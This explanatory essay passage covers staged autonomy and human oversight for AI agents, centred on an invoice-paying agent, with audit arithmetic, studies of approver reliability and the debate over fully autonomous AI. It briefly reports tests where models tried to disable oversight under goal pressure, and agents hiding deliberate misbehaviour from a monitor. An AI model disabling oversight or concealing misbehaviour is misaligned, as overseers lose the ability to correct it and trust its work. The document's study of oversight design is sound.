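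An expiry date on a permission catches gradual changes that set off no alarm. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) recommends a table for a company's security agents, with one row for each workflow. Each row records how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who is accountable for it, where a person can intervene, what risk remains, what reopens the decision and when the permission expires. Zeltser says the same columns would work for an agent that pays invoices. Many organisations have no such record. In a 2026 survey that Zeltser cites, 39% said they used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy.

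Withdrawing permission also has to stop actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Suppose a company suspends its agent on Thursday night, with forty approved payments queued for Friday's bank run. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* handles this by numbering each version of an agent's authority. If an order was approved under version 41 and the agent's authority has since been reduced in version 42, the final checkpoint rejects the order. The scheme worked in tests with a trading agent and a simulated broker. It also allows authority to be restored. In a market crisis, the trading agent might be limited to smaller trades, to trades a human approves or to recommendations only, then regain its earlier authority when new evidence supports it.

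### The invoice agent's path

The invoice company could combine these ideas by first setting a ceiling of £5,000 per payment and £20,000 per day for payments without approval. Changes to bank details would always need a person. The agent would then move through four steps below that ceiling.

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposals only | Draft payments for a clerk to make | Good results on past invoices, including forgeries and invoices with missing records | Repeated bad drafts |
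| 2. Approved payments | Send each payment once a clerk approves it | Close agreement with clerks who judged the same invoices without seeing its drafts, and proof that a rejected payment really stops | More corrections to sums or accounts |
| 3. Capped payments | Pay up to £500 alone at the end of each day, with a clerk able to stop the run and auditors checking a random sample | Enough clean payments to meet the company's error limit, separate tests on forgeries, and fallback drills | An audit that finds a wrong payment, or a missed forgery |
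| 4. Unsupervised work | Pay up to £5,000 at once with nobody standing by | Clean audits over a set period, confirmed by someone outside the team that runs the agent | A serious incident, or the grant's expiry |

For a limit of 1 error in 1,000, the third step requires almost 3,000 clean payments, or about four months of work. Those payments are good evidence about the kind of invoices the agent has handled. But the fourth step adds larger invoices, which fraudsters have more reason to forge, so a clean record on £400 invoices is weak evidence about £4,000 ones. The company should therefore take some of its evidence for the fourth step from the larger invoices that clerks were still approving during the third.

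When the agent gets a new model, it should return to the first step, though not necessarily for long. The company can test the new version on thousands of stored invoices overnight, then require approval for its payments for a shorter period than before. When the agent gets a new tool, the company needs to reconsider permission only for the actions the tool affects. If the delivery records go offline, the agent should hold its payments until they return, but it should keep its current permissions because it hasn't done anything wrong.

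Audits continue in the fourth step, but they detect trouble slowly. If the error rate rises to 1%, a monthly check of 100 random payments has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake, and at 5% it will almost certainly find one. The daily ceiling limits the damage in the meantime. With weekly audits, a completely untrustworthy agent could take £100,000 over five working days before anyone looked. If the company can't bear that loss, it should lower the ceiling or audit more often.

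The company could skip all this and let the agent work alone after a good test. That may be reasonable for work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and undo, because the company will soon learn from ordinary use how good the agent is. But if the agent handles payments, the company would lose money in finding this out.

The ladder's drawback is that it is slow. Developers may release a new model before the agent has finished the third step, and a company that always upgrades might never reach the fourth.

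The alternative is to have a clerk approve every payment indefinitely. At three minutes each, 800 payments a month take 40 hours. The clerk's wages are well spent only if the clerk catches a good share of the errors.

### How reliable is the supervisor?

Approval records can't show whether an agent should be allowed to run unsupervised. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Nearly all the requests may be fine, or users may be approving them out of habit. A clerk who rejected 3% of payments at random would have the same approval rate, but would stop only about 3% of the wrong ones.

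Laboratory studies show that how carefully people check depends heavily on the conditions. Jarmak reviews several:

- Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments and found that people engaged more with the task, and relied less blindly on AI, when checking was easier or the stakes were higher.
- Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people and found that designs which forced them to think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance. Explanations from the AI had failed to do so.
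- Tang and colleagues observed 28 programmers, who were unreliable at recognising machine-written code. Those who knew that a program had generated the code searched and verified more, and repaired it better, but with more mental effort.

These findings suggest ways to improve approval, such as putting the order and the delivery record next to the approve button. They don't provide an error rate for a clerk who has seen hundreds of correct invoices this month, so the company has to measure that itself.

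One way to measure how many of the agent's errors the clerk catches is to plant known errors among the ordinary approvals, with a safeguard that stops the money from leaving. Suppose the clerk catches 30 of 50, a rate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. If the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, or four a month, the clerk would miss one or two of them. The remaining error rate would be 0.2%, twice the company's limit. A company that refused to let this agent work alone because it makes too many errors would also have to refuse to let it work with this clerk checking its payments.

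Jarmak suggests testing whether reviewers understand what they are approving. For example, a clerk approving a payment could predict which account will receive the money and how to get it back, before seeing the answers. Angelidis and colleagues argue that an agent must also show its evidence and uncertainty, or even a conscientious reviewer will end up rubber-stamping a long analysis.

Showing people fewer cases may help. In an experiment by Kale and colleagues, an AI monitor chose which cases to send to a person, which raised the detection rate by about 15% while keeping false alarms at 1%. The agents were hiding deliberate misbehaviour, so the gain may be different for honest mistakes with invoices.

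### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think AI agents should never reach the highest level of autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) assessed agents against fourteen values. They found that more autonomy brought both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but that the risks to privacy, safety and security simply grew as people gave up control. For example, an agent that can use someone's bank account to buy things for them can also drain it.

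Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. With less autonomous agents, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block known dangers in advance. An agent that creates new code may get around those blocks in ways nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues see many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

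In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) oppose AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They cite tests in which models tried to disable oversight after researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal. If a system can replace the goal people gave it, its record under the old goal is a poor guide to what it will do next. Adewumi and colleagues set no time limit on their position because they think some of their twelve arguments will hold however good the technology becomes.

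Those arguments vary in strength. Job losses and bias are serious concerns, but supervised AI causes them too. Adewumi and colleagues also argue that people accept AI output without checking it. That is a good reason to keep a check on AI, but it also weakens the case for human oversight, the remedy they propose, because the overseers may accept the output unchecked too. They leave developers to work out how the oversight should operate in each case.

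The invoice agent isn't fully autonomous on either definition, even in its fourth step. It pursues a goal the company chose and works within limits it can't change, and the company can stop it. So these arguments don't rule out unsupervised work, but they do support keeping the ceiling, as Zhang and Zhang recommend. *ARC* similarly offers no route to its highest level, which would have neither supervision nor limits.

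Governments have started to make the same demand. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain will seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it leads the G20 in 2027. One of its four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

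A rule that people must be able to step in doesn't necessarily require them to approve each action. The invoice company can audit its agent and switch it off, so in one sense it has kept control, but it can't step in before a particular payment leaves. If the Compact required the company to be able to do that, the fourth step would break the rule, but the end-of-day payments in the third step would probably comply.

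Defenders of more autonomy give several replies. One is the exception that Feng and colleagues make for closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. This is convincing as long as the environment is closed. But people usually want to use what the agent produces, and then someone has to check it before it leaves the environment.

Low stakes are another reason to let an agent run unsupervised. If an agent wrongly discards a clear satellite image as cloudy, an analyst can usually find another in a few minutes. Angelidis and colleagues would allow L5 for work like this, provided people monitor the agent and revoke its permission if its performance drifts.

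Feng and colleagues suggest that human intervention can make the results worse, though they give no measured example. This could happen with a very accurate agent. Suppose the invoice agent gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong and the clerk corrects 80% of those errors. If the clerk also wrongly changes more than about 1 in 1,250 of the correct payments, the review adds more errors than it removes.

In response to the related argument that people slow progress down, Adewumi and colleagues say that removing people would leave them redundant and without a sense of value. That may be a good reason to keep people involved in some work, but it would not help a patient if a tired reviewer overturned a correct diagnosis. Where review makes results worse, a company should stop letting reviewers change individual results, but it can still let them audit the agent and shut it down.
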